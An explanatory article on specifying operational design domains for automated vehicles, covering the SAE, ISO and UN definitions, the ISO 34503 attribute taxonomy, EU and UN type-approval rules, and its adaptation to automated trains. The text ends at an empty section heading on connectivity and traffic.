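# Specifying operational design domains across road vehicles, trains, aircraft, ships and robots

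## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which an automated system is designed to work, including its location, the weather, its speed and the other users around it. The term was developed for automated road vehicles, and people who build trains, aircraft, ships, farm machinery and other robots have since adapted it.

A driverless shuttle on a fixed route is about the simplest case. The Med City Mover ran a tight loop through downtown Rochester, Minnesota, with an attendant on board. According to the Star Tribune's *Driverless shuttle survives its first Minnesota winter*, it passed road works, building sites, cyclists, shoppers and the patients and staff of the Mayo Clinic. The state transport department worked with the city and the construction firms to make a path around the road works, but the road works could still put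 the shuttle into manual mode, with the attendant in control.

The makers of such a shuttle have to state the conditions they built it for. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task without a human driver. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft would require manufacturers to describe these conditions. For a shuttle, they would be the streets of the loop, the type and state of the road, its speed limits, the weather, the light, other road users and the surrounding traffic. The UN's vehicle forum adopted global rules for these systems in June (UN News, 2026).

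Waymo, which runs driverless cars, has used nearly the same example to show that an ODD can be as narrow as one fixed route on slow public streets or private land, in mild weather and by day. The example appears in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a study of low-speed automated vehicles that the British transport ministry commissioned from the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA and its partners.

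### Three definitions

Most people in the field start from SAE J3016, the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) standard that defines the terms of driving automation. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon (2024), in *A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations*, quote its definition alongside two others. It defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a given driving automation system, or a feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include, but are not limited to, limits of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. The British Standards Institution (BSI) adopted the core wording in January 2020 and had not changed it by the fifth version of its entry, *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023).

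SAE defines an ODD for a *given* system or feature, so a car with one function for motorways and another for parking has two ODDs. The definition covers conditions the system needs as well as those it cannot handle. For example, a motorway function may depend on a barrier between the carriageways.

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, defines it more broadly, as the "set of environments and situations the item is intended to operate within". An "item" need not be a road vehicle, and "situations" covers more than conditions. For example, a child running out from behind a parked van is a situation, but few engineers would call it an operating condition. However, "intended to operate" could refer to the designers' intent or the operator's, and much of what follows depends on distinguishing the two.

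The UN's road-traffic body, the Economic Commission for Europe, has used a definition close to SAE's that lists the kinds of condition, such as traffic, infrastructure and weather, in its main clause. A more recent UN proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, defines the ODD more briefly and ties it to a single ADS feature.

The UN experts had more trouble agreeing whether conditions inside the vehicle count. China proposed a separate term, "operational design conditions", according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs. Drafting notes in Law Insider's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) definition* include a Chinese footnote that would confine the ODD to the vehicle's external environment, and a British comment that its parameters should include the maximum allowable speed. Under the Chinese definition, battery charge would not be part of the ODD, even when it is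 low enough to limit the shuttle. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since included the wider term, "operational design conditions", in an annex to its own standard for road vehicles.

### Levels of automation

SAE J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0, where a person does everything, to 5. At level 1 the system either steers or controls speed. At level 2 it does both while a person watches the road. A level 3 system performs the whole driving task but may need a person to take over, and a level 4 system performs it without needing a person as a fallback. Levels 1 to 4 work only within a limited ODD. Level 5 differs from level 4 only in having an unlimited ODD.

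ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), applies mainly to automation levels 3 and 4. HORIBA MIRA explains why the ODD matters much more at these levels than in driver assistance. If an emergency braking system misses a hazard, an attentive driver can still respond, so its makers can describe its operating conditions loosely and test a few simple layouts. From level 3 upwards, no one is watching in the same way, so any condition the makers failed to consider is itself a danger.

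### Four sets of conditions

ISO distinguishes the ODD from three other concepts that people easily confuse with it. Shakeri's *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs* gives a small example with two attributes, road type (motorway, regional or rural) and time of day (day or night). These attributes have six combinations, and each of the four terms covers some of them. The ODD and the target domain in this table are invented to complete the example.

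| Term | What the conditions belong to | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational domain (OD) | No system in particular | All six combinations |
| Operational design domain (ODD) | One system or feature | Motorway by day, motorway by night, regional road by day |
| Target operational domain (TOD) | One place of use | Regional road by day, regional road by night |
| Current operational domain (COD) | One moment | Regional road by day |

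An operational domain (OD) is any set of operating conditions. It can describe a real region or, as FAME's *Operational domain (OD)* (2025) notes, synthetic conditions created for testing. In aviation, the term has a different meaning. The operational design domain (ODD) is a specification that makers write for their product. The target operational domain (TOD) describes a place, and several makers' products may have to operate in the same place. The current operational domain (COD) is the set of conditions around the vehicle now, and it changes as the vehicle moves and the light fades.

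An ODD is a set of combinations of conditions, which is easy to miss when it is written as a list of separate limits. HORIBA MIRA quotes trial guidance from Zenzic, a British body for connected and automated vehicles, which gives the example of a vehicle that may travel at 70 mph on a dry day but only 40 mph in rain. That ODD includes driving in rain and driving at 70 mph, but not driving at 70 mph in rain.

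### One shuttle in two towns

HORIBA MIRA also works through an example with roundabouts, which is easiest to follow when split across two towns. The makers of a shuttle designed it for roundabouts with a radius of 4 to 25 metres, measured at the centre of the lane. In the first town, the route has only roundabouts of 4 to 15 metres. These all fall inside the ODD, so the makers' analysis and tests already cover them. The work on roundabouts of 15 to 25 metres is unnecessary for this town, though it may be useful elsewhere.

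The second town looks much the same, but the route there includes a roundabout with a radius of 3.8 metres. The shuttle and its software haven't changed, but the TOD now includes something the ODD does not. Either the makers extend the ODD, which requires redesign and testing, or the operator shrinks the TOD by rerouting the shuttle.

*Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems*, from WMG at the University of Warwick, makes the general point that a system with a proven ODD may be safe in Area 1 and unsafe in Area 2, depending on how far the ODD overlaps each area's TOD. "Unsafe" is a little strong for 20 centimetres, since the shuttle may well get round, but nobody has a reason to rely on it, and in safety engineering that is enough to stop the service.

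HORIBA MIRA wants every TOD to name the actual route or fenced-off area, and it would not let a regulator approve a system for Milton Keynes based on tests in Greenwich and Coventry. It argues that roads vary too much for "go-anywhere" approvals to be practicable in the foreseeable future. The people it consulted were widely split on tying the TOD to a location, and a significant minority saw no need for a TOD at all because they thought an ODD could cover the deployment. The roundabout example is a fair answer to that minority, because if only one set of conditions is written down, there is nothing to compare the 3.8 metres with.

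### Unsettled usage

The vocabulary is still new, and people use it loosely. HORIBA MIRA presented the TOD as a new concept in 2022, and ISO standardised it a year later. In FAME's European glossary for automated mobility, *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025) lists "current operational domain" and "target operational domain" as synonyms of ODD. But the same glossary's *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024) follows ISO in allowing a TOD to include conditions outside the ODD. The two entries contradict each other, and the one that lists synonyms is wrong.

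Sources also disagree about how the TOD and the ODD relate. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon read ISO as making the TOD a superset of the ODD, containing all of it and more. WMG and HORIBA MIRA draw the two as overlapping areas. ISO's own text can support most readings, because it states that the TOD will "often" be a superset of the ODD, that the ODD of any system operating in a TOD can be expected to be a superset of the TOD, and that either may be the superset.

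Anyone who wants to run a service should ensure that the ODD covers the TOD. In practice, some of the TOD usually lies outside the ODD, because the real world always has oddities that no specification foresaw. The ODD can also include conditions that the TOD lacks. In the second town, for example, the shuttle's ODD includes 20-metre roundabouts, which the town doesn't have, but not the town's 3.8-metre roundabout. It is therefore safer to start by assuming that the ODD and TOD overlap than that one contains the other. This also keeps in view the part of the TOD outside the ODD, for which ISO calls for measures to reduce the risk.

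### Two safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Because the ODD and the TOD are different, WMG splits the argument in two. The system safety case argues that the system is safe in its ODD, and it stays the same across deployments until someone modifies the system. The operational safety case argues that the system is safe in its TOD, and it changes with every deployment.

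HORIBA MIRA makes the same division under slightly different names. The manufacturer submits the system safety case report, and the operator submits a *deployment* safety case report, which covers the hazards of the particular route and matters such as repairs and maintenance. One person it consulted gave the example of a route that passes an eye hospital or a school. A general entry for "pedestrians" in a manufacturer's ODD would not show such hazards, or those of a loop with many Mayo Clinic patients.

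### What an ODD leaves out

Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, ran a driverless shuttle and named safety as the most important factor in choosing its route, setting its operating speed and programming its behaviour at intersections (Mcity, 2018). An ODD can specify the route and speed, and it may include junctions without traffic lights. The shuttle's behaviour at intersections, including how long it waits and for whom, belongs in a separate statement, not in the ODD. WMG treats the ODD and the behaviour statement together as the concept of the system.

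ISO similarly distinguishes an ODD from a test scenario. "Cyclists present" is an ODD condition. A scenario adds events and triggers, such as a cyclist swinging out around a parked van just as the shuttle pulls away.

An ODD also doesn't describe how the system works. HORIBA MIRA asks manufacturers to describe the technical design separately and to add a minimum equipment list, an idea in UL 4600 that came from aerospace. The list names the parts that must be free of faults for the system to run in a given mode. But faults can also affect the conditions in which a vehicle can operate. A shuttle with one sensor not working might still be fit for service at lower speed or in clear weather, so a single vehicle may need several ODDs for different states of repair.

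An ODD states the conditions a system is designed for, but it does not prove that the system can operate safely in them. The standards' wording can mislead on this point, because ISO's introduction refers to conditions in which the system "can perform" the driving task safely, while SAE says only "designed to function". A manufacturer that includes heavy rain in an ODD still needs a test programme to show that the vehicle can handle it, and ISO 34503 does not cover test procedures for individual attributes. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an SAE programme, holds that no third party can determine a vehicle's complete ODD by testing it, so it makes manufacturers responsible for describing the ODD in enough detail.

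### What people use it for

Developers first need the ODD to write requirements, because driving on unlit roads at night requires a different camera from driving in daylight. Customers may also write one. ISO gives the example of a city council that includes an ODD in its specification when it buys a mobility service. AVSC would object that an ODD is part of a product's design and that outsiders can only impose particular limits on it, such as a local ban on driverless operation in certain zones at certain hours. By ISO's own definitions, the council's ODD is closer to a TOD.

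When part of a system learns its behaviour from data, developers can check that data against the ODD. HORIBA MIRA wants manufacturers to audit training data for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and completeness is hard to judge until someone has defined what the data should cover. The level of detail in the ODD matters, because a data set with hardly any wheelchair users would look complete against an ODD that lists only "pedestrians". WMG asks for an ODD to record the diversity of the people a vehicle will encounter, including skin colour and disability.

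Testers use the ODD to choose scenarios and to sort them by whether they fall inside it, outside it or on its boundary. ISO wants some scenarios from outside the ODD, to make sure that people cannot misuse the system where it was never meant to run. The conditions in the ODD also determine how accurate a simulator must be. WMG points out that if the ODD includes rain, the simulator must reproduce the effects of rain on the sensors. The test results then go into the system safety case as evidence.

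The last use of an operational design domain is to inform people about the vehicle. ISO uses the term "informed safety" to mean that users know what the vehicle can and cannot do, and AVSC adds that regulators and road operators also need the description. Passengers don't need to be told about some limits, because the system enforces them. In the account that HORIBA MIRA quotes, Waymo's passengers cannot choose a destination outside the approved area, and the software will not plan a route that leaves it.

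## The road-vehicle taxonomy and its use in regulation

People outside a company need to compare its ODD with those of other companies. If one shuttle maker writes "light rain" and another writes "drizzle", a city choosing between them can't tell which vehicle can handle heavier rain. A taxonomy gives every maker the same ordered list of attributes to choose from. The main one for road vehicles is in ISO 34503, which railway researchers have since used as a model.

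### From the American list to the international one

The US transport department's 2016 definition of an ODD, quoted in DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), a paper from the French transport ministry, covered road types, speeds, weather and daylight. In 2017 the department's road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), encouraged companies to document an ODD for every system they ran on public roads. NHTSA published a first taxonomy in 2018, in a report by Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka on test cases for automated driving. Its six main headings were physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones.

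In 2020 BSI published a different arrangement as PAS 1883, a publicly available specification, which BSI can produce faster than a full standard. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon trace ISO 34503 back to PAS 1883. ISO 34503 was still in its first edition in May 2026.

ISO 34503 has three top-level classes, whereas the American list had six. It puts zones under scenery and connectivity under environmental conditions, alongside weather. Like weather, connectivity can change while the road stays the same. For example, a shuttle that depends on a mobile network can lose its signal much as it can lose visibility in fog.

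### What ISO 34503 lists

| Top class | Attributes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Zones, drivable area, junctions, basic road structures, special structures, temporary structures | School zone, lane marking, roundabout |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, particulates, illumination, connectivity | Air temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic agents, the subject vehicle | Pedestrians, the vehicle's own speed |

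Scenery means anything that stays in place, even if its state changes. ISO therefore counts traffic lights, which change colour, and bridges that open for ships as scenery. Snow is classed as an environmental condition while it is falling and as a type of road edge once a plough has piled it along the kerb.

The drivable area has the most detail, with six groups of attributes: type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge and surface. The types run from motorways to parking spaces and spaces that vehicles share with pedestrians, and each should have its speed limits. ISO describes geometry in three planes. The horizontal plane covers straights and curves, and makers should measure curves by radius. The transverse plane covers dividers, barriers and banking, and the longitudinal plane covers whether the road climbs, falls or stays level. Signs have attributes for their purpose, whether their message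 varies, and the language of any text.

A maker can use a zone as a shortcut by naming a port, a school zone or any area with a mapped boundary. Everything inside the zone then belongs to the ODD unless the maker excludes it. The list also includes "interference zones", such as streets between tall buildings or under dense foliage, presumably because the buildings and foliage disturb positioning and radio signals.

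The same rule of inclusion applies throughout the list. A maker who names a broad attribute also includes every predefined attribute beneath it, so a short ODD can cover more conditions than a longer one. "Rainfall" alone, for example, includes a cloudburst. If a shuttle can handle only light rain, its makers have to specify this at a lower level. They can also add a time limit, and ISO gives the example of up to two minutes of heavy rainfall.

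ISO requires an objective measurement for every attribute a maker uses, but it doesn't always supply one. Curves are measured by radius and rain by rate, but lane markings are classed as clear, blurred, temporary or absent, with no scale of wear to separate clear from blurred. ISO also leaves the parties to define the quality of signs. Two makers could therefore both declare "clear lane markings" and mean different levels of wear. Makers may also extend the taxonomy if they justify each new attribute, put it in the right place and don't contradict the existing ones. Allowing extensions is sensible because no committee could list every kind of road, but each one makes two ODDs a little harder to compare.

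### Where light rain ends

Weather is where the numbers are firmest. ISO 34503 has five classes of rainfall by millimetres per hour and three of snowfall by visibility, and ISO ends light rain at 2.5 mm per hour. The best practice from AVSC (2020), the SAE consortium, ends it at the same rate. Its own classes, which it took from the American Meteorological Society, are these:

| Condition | Light | Moderate | Heavy |
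|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (mm per hour) | Under 2.5 | 2.6 to 7.6 | Over 7.6 |
| Snow (visibility) | 1 km or more | 0.5 to 1 km | Under 0.5 km |

AVSC also grades fog in five steps, the most severe of which begins when visibility drops to about 61 metres. The scheme sets no upper limit for heavy rain, so a manufacturer that permits heavy rain permits rain of any intensity. Measuring snow by visibility suits cameras, but it leaves out the condition of the road, which may still be impassable after the snow stops falling. A careful ODD therefore also needs a limit for the road surface, which both documents provide for.

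AVSC, ISO and DGITM disagree more fundamentally about what such a limit is for. In AVSC's view, "moderate rain" stands for how much rain obscures the sensors, and it gives people a reasonable idea of when the service will run. A maker who uses the label does not promise that the vehicle measures rainfall. ISO wants attributes that let the system determine whether it is still inside its ODD. DGITM is stricter and would exclude any attribute that neither the vehicle nor its supporting equipment can observe.

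The difference matters most after a crash, when an investigator would want to know how the system should have behaved. AVSC warns that its everyday terms may not be suitable for working this out. It says elsewhere that an ODD must use terms the system can identify or infer, so the practical answer may be to write the limit twice, once for passengers and once for the vehicle, and to show how the two correspond.

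### Starting from the road

AVSC wrote for fleets of level 4 vehicles, whose operators decide where they run, so it recommends starting the specification from particular mapped streets. It advises makers against working from the top down by naming classes of road, such as minor arterials and collector roads. American road classes are subjective, authorities apply them inconsistently, and two roads of the same class can differ in many ways that matter to an automated vehicle.

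For the shuttle in Rochester, the method would work roughly as follows. The makers first map the loop, which excludes most of the world's roads and much of its weather. They then record its fixed features: bends, surface, signals, lighting, speed limits, school and hospital zones, and where satellite and mobile signals reach. They can also record some less obvious conditions in advance, such as which places tend to flood and the angle of the sun at each hour. Next, they test the shuttle on those streets to find the objects, zones and conditions it has to avoid. Finally, they write a narrative stating which sections, times and conditions are permitted and which are not. They may have to revise the narrative if long-term road works change the route.

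This method derives the ODD from the TOD. The makers would find the roundabout with a radius of 3.8 metres while recording the fixed features, before anyone had promised the town a service. The drawback is that a narrative about downtown Rochester is of little use in a second town. ISO's list of attributes applies anywhere, but using it doesn't guarantee that anyone has looked at the street. A maker can combine the two approaches fairly easily by surveying the streets as AVSC recommends and describing what it finds in ISO's terms.

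### Who should write the limits

AVSC holds that outsiders cannot specify an ODD because the limits depend on the maker's technology, the service it wants to sell, its business model and the risks it has to manage. Sensors and the software that combines their signals also differ widely between developers, so the same fog may stop one vehicle and barely affect another.

DGITM faces the same difficulty from the regulator's side. If each ODD follows from the capabilities of one system, so do the terms its makers use to describe it, which makes those terms hard to standardise. For instance, one system may recognise a pedestrian more by speed than by size, so you would learn little about that system from a common limit on size. Detection limits are also probably the figures companies most want to keep secret.

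France still needs common terms. A decree of June 2021 distinguishes the design domain of the driving system on the vehicle, the design domain of the whole technical system including roadside equipment, and the domain of use on a particular route. Someone has to check that the three are consistent, which they can't do if the vehicle's makers and the route's surveyors use different terms.

Like ISO, DGITM covers hazards and the system's responses to them in the test scenarios rather than the ODD, which avoids part of the difficulty. There is also a legal reason to keep hazards out of the ODD. If they were included, a car might count as highly automated for some hazards and only partly automated for others, and its driver would have to know which. Few drivers could learn such a list, let alone one for every car they use. DGITM admits that the distinction between hazards and ODD conditions is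 not sharp, because visibility and traffic density also affect how well a system copes.

AVSC's argument holds for the values in an ODD but not for its vocabulary. Only the makers can say whether their shuttle should stop at 2.5 or 7.6 mm of rain an hour. But they can give the figure in millimetres per hour whatever sensors they use, and AVSC's own lexicon exists to encourage this. Regulators can also set an outer boundary without designing the product, as UN Regulation 157 does for cars that keep their lane automatically. In the definition that DGITM quotes, the manufacturer's ODD consists of operating conditions "within the boundaries fixed by this regulation".

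### The people inside

The ISO taxonomy mostly covers conditions outside the vehicle. It includes the subject vehicle among the dynamic elements, but other conditions inside the vehicle appear only in an informative annex, so a manufacturer can follow the standard without stating them. China's recommended national standard, GB/T 45312-2025, covers the state of the occupants and the vehicle as well as the environment. This is the broader concept of "operational design conditions" that China had proposed at the UN.

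The case for including the driver's state in the ODD is strongest at level 3, where the system may need a person to take over. If the driver is asleep, a level 3 motorway function is outside the conditions its makers designed it for, even on a dry, empty road. Whether to call that an ODD condition is partly a matter of taste. But if a buyer is comparing a Chinese declaration with a European one, and one of them doesn't mention the driver or the battery, the buyer should check whether there is no limit or the maker states it elsewhere.

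### European type approval

In type approval, an authority certifies a vehicle design before the maker sells it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* applied this procedure to fully automated vehicles and took effect in September 2022. It covers three uses: vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run "hub-to-hub" on a predefined route, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself.

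The manufacturer sets the ODD and must describe it in the application. The manufacturer must also explain how the design keeps the vehicle safe when conditions exceed the ODD, and declare that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. The application includes an operating manual that lists restrictions, such as a speed limit, driving only in a dedicated lane or not driving in snow.

The system itself must recognise seven kinds of condition:

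- rain and snow
- time of day
- light intensity
- fog and mist
- road and lane markings
- the category of road
- the geographical area, where this applies

The European Commission gives no thresholds for these, so manufacturers' limits for rain may differ. An annex describes an ODD in terms of scenery, environmental conditions, dynamic elements and "operational constraints". The first three are the classes that ISO published a year later, and the fourth is a heading from the American list of 2018.

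National approval authorities, or technical services acting for them, check the application. They assess the safety concept, audit the company's safety management and carry out spot checks and tests. The authority may test any of the performance requirements, including whether the system can recognise the limits of its ODD.

The ODD also affects how safe the vehicle has to be. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as a higher risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations *within the ODD*. A shuttle restricted to slow streets in dry weather must therefore be at least as safe as a manually driven vehicle providing a comparable service in those conditions. The Commission's regulation gives an indicative market-wide limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, though makers may justify another measure.

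*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. The EU had allowed driverless vehicles only as a small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The European Commission decided to start lifting this limit with valet parking, which has about the least demanding ODD of the three uses. It first added technical requirements for valet parking, including a maximum speed of 30 km/h.

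The amendment also changed the legal definition of valet parking, which in 2022 took place "within predefined parking facilities" and now takes place within an ODD. The ODD must specify whether anyone may be in the car while it parks. If not, the feature may operate only when no person or animal is inside. For parking, at least, the European Commission treats the presence of occupants as part of the ODD, much as China does. It also requires manufacturers to specify the smallest vulnerable road user that the feature can detect and react to, the kind of figure that DGITM expected companies to guard.

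### The two UN texts

The UN's vehicle forum adopted global rules for self-driving cars on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules consist of two texts. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's type approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation for countries with different certification systems. François Guichard, secretary of the working party that prepared the rules, said in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) that Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US had endorsed them.

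The draft has been endorsed but is not yet law. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement of the draft, numbered 185, and gave them six months to object. It will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object.

Countries apply the Global Technical Regulation through national rules. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on the same day in July. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies from 1 July 2027 to new types of vehicle with level 3 or 4 systems and from 1 July 2028 to all types. In Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), the Chinese industry ministry said that its standards would build on the UN text with more detailed technical requirements and more training and information for users.

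According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor their vehicles after sale. The ODD is used in the safety case. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes Regulation 185 as requiring a manufacturer to explain how its choice of scenarios gives "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", including the methods, metrics and targets used. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading, but the passages it quotes are specific enough to support one.

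Assessors will judge how much coverage is reasonable. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that both texts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). The accompanying guidance document covers in detail how to define an ODD but, according to GlobalAutoRegs, introduces no new obligations. A common vocabulary in the guidance would therefore help assessors, but manufacturers would not be required to use it.

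In April 2026 the experts were still working out how to describe the links between parts of an ODD. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) records WMG's proposal that a sentence on these links should cover the values of attributes as well as the attributes themselves. The change is small but right, because rain may halve a shuttle's permitted speed only when it exceeds a certain rate.

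The other proposal deals with a move to a second town. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the ODD can stay as it is if the new area lies within it and the maker has considered the area's conditions. But if the maker has not yet shown that the system can comply with the area's traffic laws or driving behaviour, the safety case must be amended. HORIBA MIRA, which wanted every approval to name the actual route or site, would find this too lenient.

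The authority that grants the approval checks the ODD. When Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also applied to countries that receive vehicles approved elsewhere, the British representative said that they did not, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A receiving country thus relies on another authority's reading of the ODD, which gives it an especially strong reason to want the ODD written in familiar terms.

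### Uncertainty inside the limits

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the European rules do not solve the main problem. Authorities cannot fully inspect an automated driving system or verify its behaviour in a laboratory, because that behaviour also emerges from encounters on open roads. The EU has responded by using ODDs to limit where and when the system drives, scenario tests to assess its overall behaviour instead of the mechanisms of its components, and on-road testing and monitoring to continue the examination after sale. Eriksson concludes that, as a result, testing and deployment are no longer separate, and the public become subjects in an experiment that does not end with type approval.

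No authority can confirm a fatality rate like the EU's by road tests before approval. A hundred vehicles driving day and night would need more than eleven years to cover ten million hours, and even then a single death, or none, would be weak evidence of the true rate. The European Commission therefore lets the authority accept the remaining risk based on documents, audits and tests, and leaves the manufacturer responsible for safety over the system's lifetime. An ODD reduces the number of situations that the documents, audits and tests have to cover, but even a mapped loop driven only on dry days has more situations than anyone can list.

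"Never resolves" is a demanding standard, though, since approval has not removed all uncertainty about ordinary cars either, and makers recall them when faults appear on the road. Eriksson is more persuasive about who bears the risk. A pedestrian in a car park has probably never seen the ODD of the car that is parking itself, and she had no say in it. She does benefit from its limits, because the car should be going no faster than 30 km/h if it misjudges her.

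## Adapting the road taxonomy to trains

Rail is the best-documented case of engineers adapting the road taxonomy to another kind of vehicle. In 2024, Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon, who work on automated locomotives at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, sorted the attributes in ISO 34503 into those they could keep, had to change or had to drop. Six months later, the German standards institute, DIN, published its own rail taxonomy. The two differ on whether the work of running a train, such as letting passengers on and off, needs its own class.

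### How trains differ from cars

Rails guide a train, so it can't swerve around a fallen tree. It also needs a long distance to stop, because it is heavy and steel wheels have little grip on steel rails. Stopping distance is roughly the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate. At an assumed steady braking rate of 0.7 metres per second squared, a train stops in about 35 metres from 25 km/h and about 1.4 km from 160 km/h.

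At the higher speed, the train's stopping distance is often longer than the range of its sensors. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon therefore confine on-board sensing mainly to trains that run "on sight", slowly enough to stop within the distance the driver can see. Trains run this way when shunting, in some emergencies and sometimes when entering or leaving a station.

Elsewhere the railway protects the track itself. Two trains may not occupy the same section at once, and interlocking equipment secures the route before a train enters it. If a driver ignores a signal, a train control system applies the brakes. Some systems send signal information to the train only at certain points, while others send it continuously through a cable in the track or by radio. A train cannot run safely without information about its route, speed limits and signals, whereas a car may still be able to drive after losing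 its mobile connection.

With these protections, a rail ODD can leave out much of what a road ODD has to describe, such as oncoming traffic drifting out of its lane. But animals can still cross a main line anywhere, and a fast train will often hit them. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon still want such obstacles in the ODD, because the system may be able to sound the whistle or report the collision. Including animals in a rail ODD therefore doesn't mean that the train will stop for them, though a passenger used to road vehicles might well assume it does.

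### Grades of automation and the driver's other work

Railways have their own automation scale, the grades of automation (GoA), which comes from two international standards for urban lines. *Safe.trAIn*, from the German safe-AI research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes the grades briefly, and its account largely matches Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon's.

| Grade | Who drives | Who does the rest |
|---|---|---|
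| GoA 0 | Driver, on sight | Driver |
| GoA 1 | Driver, on a secured route | Driver |
| GoA 2 | System, between stops | Driver, who also supervises |
| GoA 3 | System | Attendant, including doors and faults |
| GoA 4 | System | System, with no staff needed on board |

A line in Kobe, Japan, reached GoA 4 in 1981. Most lines at this grade have been closed networks, with their own tracks and no crossings. Engineers often apply the grades to the main line as well, where the driver has a wider range of tasks.

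To find out how much wider, a project for the German Centre for Rail Transport Research worked through the national driving rules. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon take ten standard tasks from it. Four of these correspond to what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, the real-time work of controlling a vehicle and responding to its surroundings: driving the train, shunting, monitoring the track, and monitoring the signals and other railway structures. The other six have no place in SAE's definition:

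- supervising passengers as they get on and off
- monitoring the train, including its brakes, doors and load
- communicating with dispatchers and other staff
- communicating with passengers, including answering emergency calls
- diagnosing faults
- preparing the train, shutting it down and parking it

Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon call these "required operating tasks". A bus driver does most of them too, but SAE's definition of driving covers only operating a vehicle in traffic. Setting the route and planning the timetable belong to neither group.

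The four driving tasks also had gaps. The German project's list had the system detect objects and possible collisions but not classify the objects, and it barely specified how the train should react. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon added classification and specified the reaction. Classification matters in a shunting yard because a locomotive has to drive up to one wagon and couple to it while avoiding all the others.

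### Sorting the attributes

Besides sorting ISO's attributes, Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon added others from the rail literature and from their own tests of shunting locomotives. The main results were these:

| Class | Taken over | Adapted | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped areas, interference zones, slopes and curves | Lanes, signs, junctions, structures | Road edge, most road zones | Stations, accidents |
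| Environmental conditions | Wind, rain, snow, particulates, daylight, cloud | Artificial light, connectivity | None named | Hail, humidity, train control |
| Dynamic elements | Density and flow of road traffic | Traffic agents, subject vehicle | None named | Train make-up, wagon brakes, parked wagons |
| Operational conditions | – | – | – | The whole class |

The weather and light categories changed least, because railways and roads are exposed to the same weather. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon kept ISO's classes of rain and snow and added hail, graded by the diameter of the stones. Hail can reduce visibility as snow does, but large stones can also damage sensors or knock them out of position. For light, they kept day, night and twilight and added lamps on trains, along tracks and at stations.

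They also count temperature as an addition, although ISO already has an entry for ambient air temperature. They contribute a five-step scale, from below −10°C to above 35°C, and a railway reason for using it, which is that hot rails deform. Humidity is new, and it matters because it affects braking. But they grade it only as low, middle or high because, they argue, it probably acts through the state of the rail and meaningful figures are hard to set. This would break ISO's rule that every attribute needs an objective measurement. A maker could avoid the problem by stating how much grip the brakes need.

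Infrastructure needed far more work. The most important new distinction is between closed and open networks. A closed network, such as a subway, has only rail traffic and no crossings. Main lines, tramways and shunting yards are open networks, where much is unpredictable. Light rail can be either, depending on how the city built it. A maker who states that a system works on "urban rail" therefore leaves out the most important condition, which is whether the network is closed or open.

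The taxonomy replaces lanes with a specification of the rails, covering the gauge, sleepers, track bed and any parallel tracks. It has no equivalent of the road edge, because a train cannot drift off its track. It also includes the clearance gauge, the space around the track that must stay free for a train to pass. Some of these details hardly affect how a train runs, but they can cause software to misread camera images. For example, software that learned to recognise brown rails on ballast could misread track with grass between the rails, a third rail for trains of another gauge, or rails painted white because of the heat.

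Road junctions become switches and crossings, and signs include signals in the cab, lights and mechanical signals beside the track, hand signals from staff and the tail light that marks the end of a train. Stations and accidents are new headings. The stations heading has attributes for the height and side of the platform and for platform doors. The accidents heading covers fire, derailed vehicles, hanging overhead wires and a bicycle or e-scooter on the track. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon justify including accidents by the harm and cost they cause. But a fire is an event, and for road vehicles both ISO and DGITM put events in test scenarios instead of the ODD. Since no operator would plan to run trains through a fire, the accidents heading is more useful as a reminder to testers than as a limit on service.

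Omissions from such a list can affect operation. In *safe.trAIn*, Weiß, Drabek and colleagues describe image software that flags anything not among the object classes in the ODD. On test images from a German freight railway, it found a person, a car and a shopping trolley on the line. It also flagged a small signal between two tracks, which was correct under its rules because the list did not include that kind of signal.

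### Connectivity and traffic

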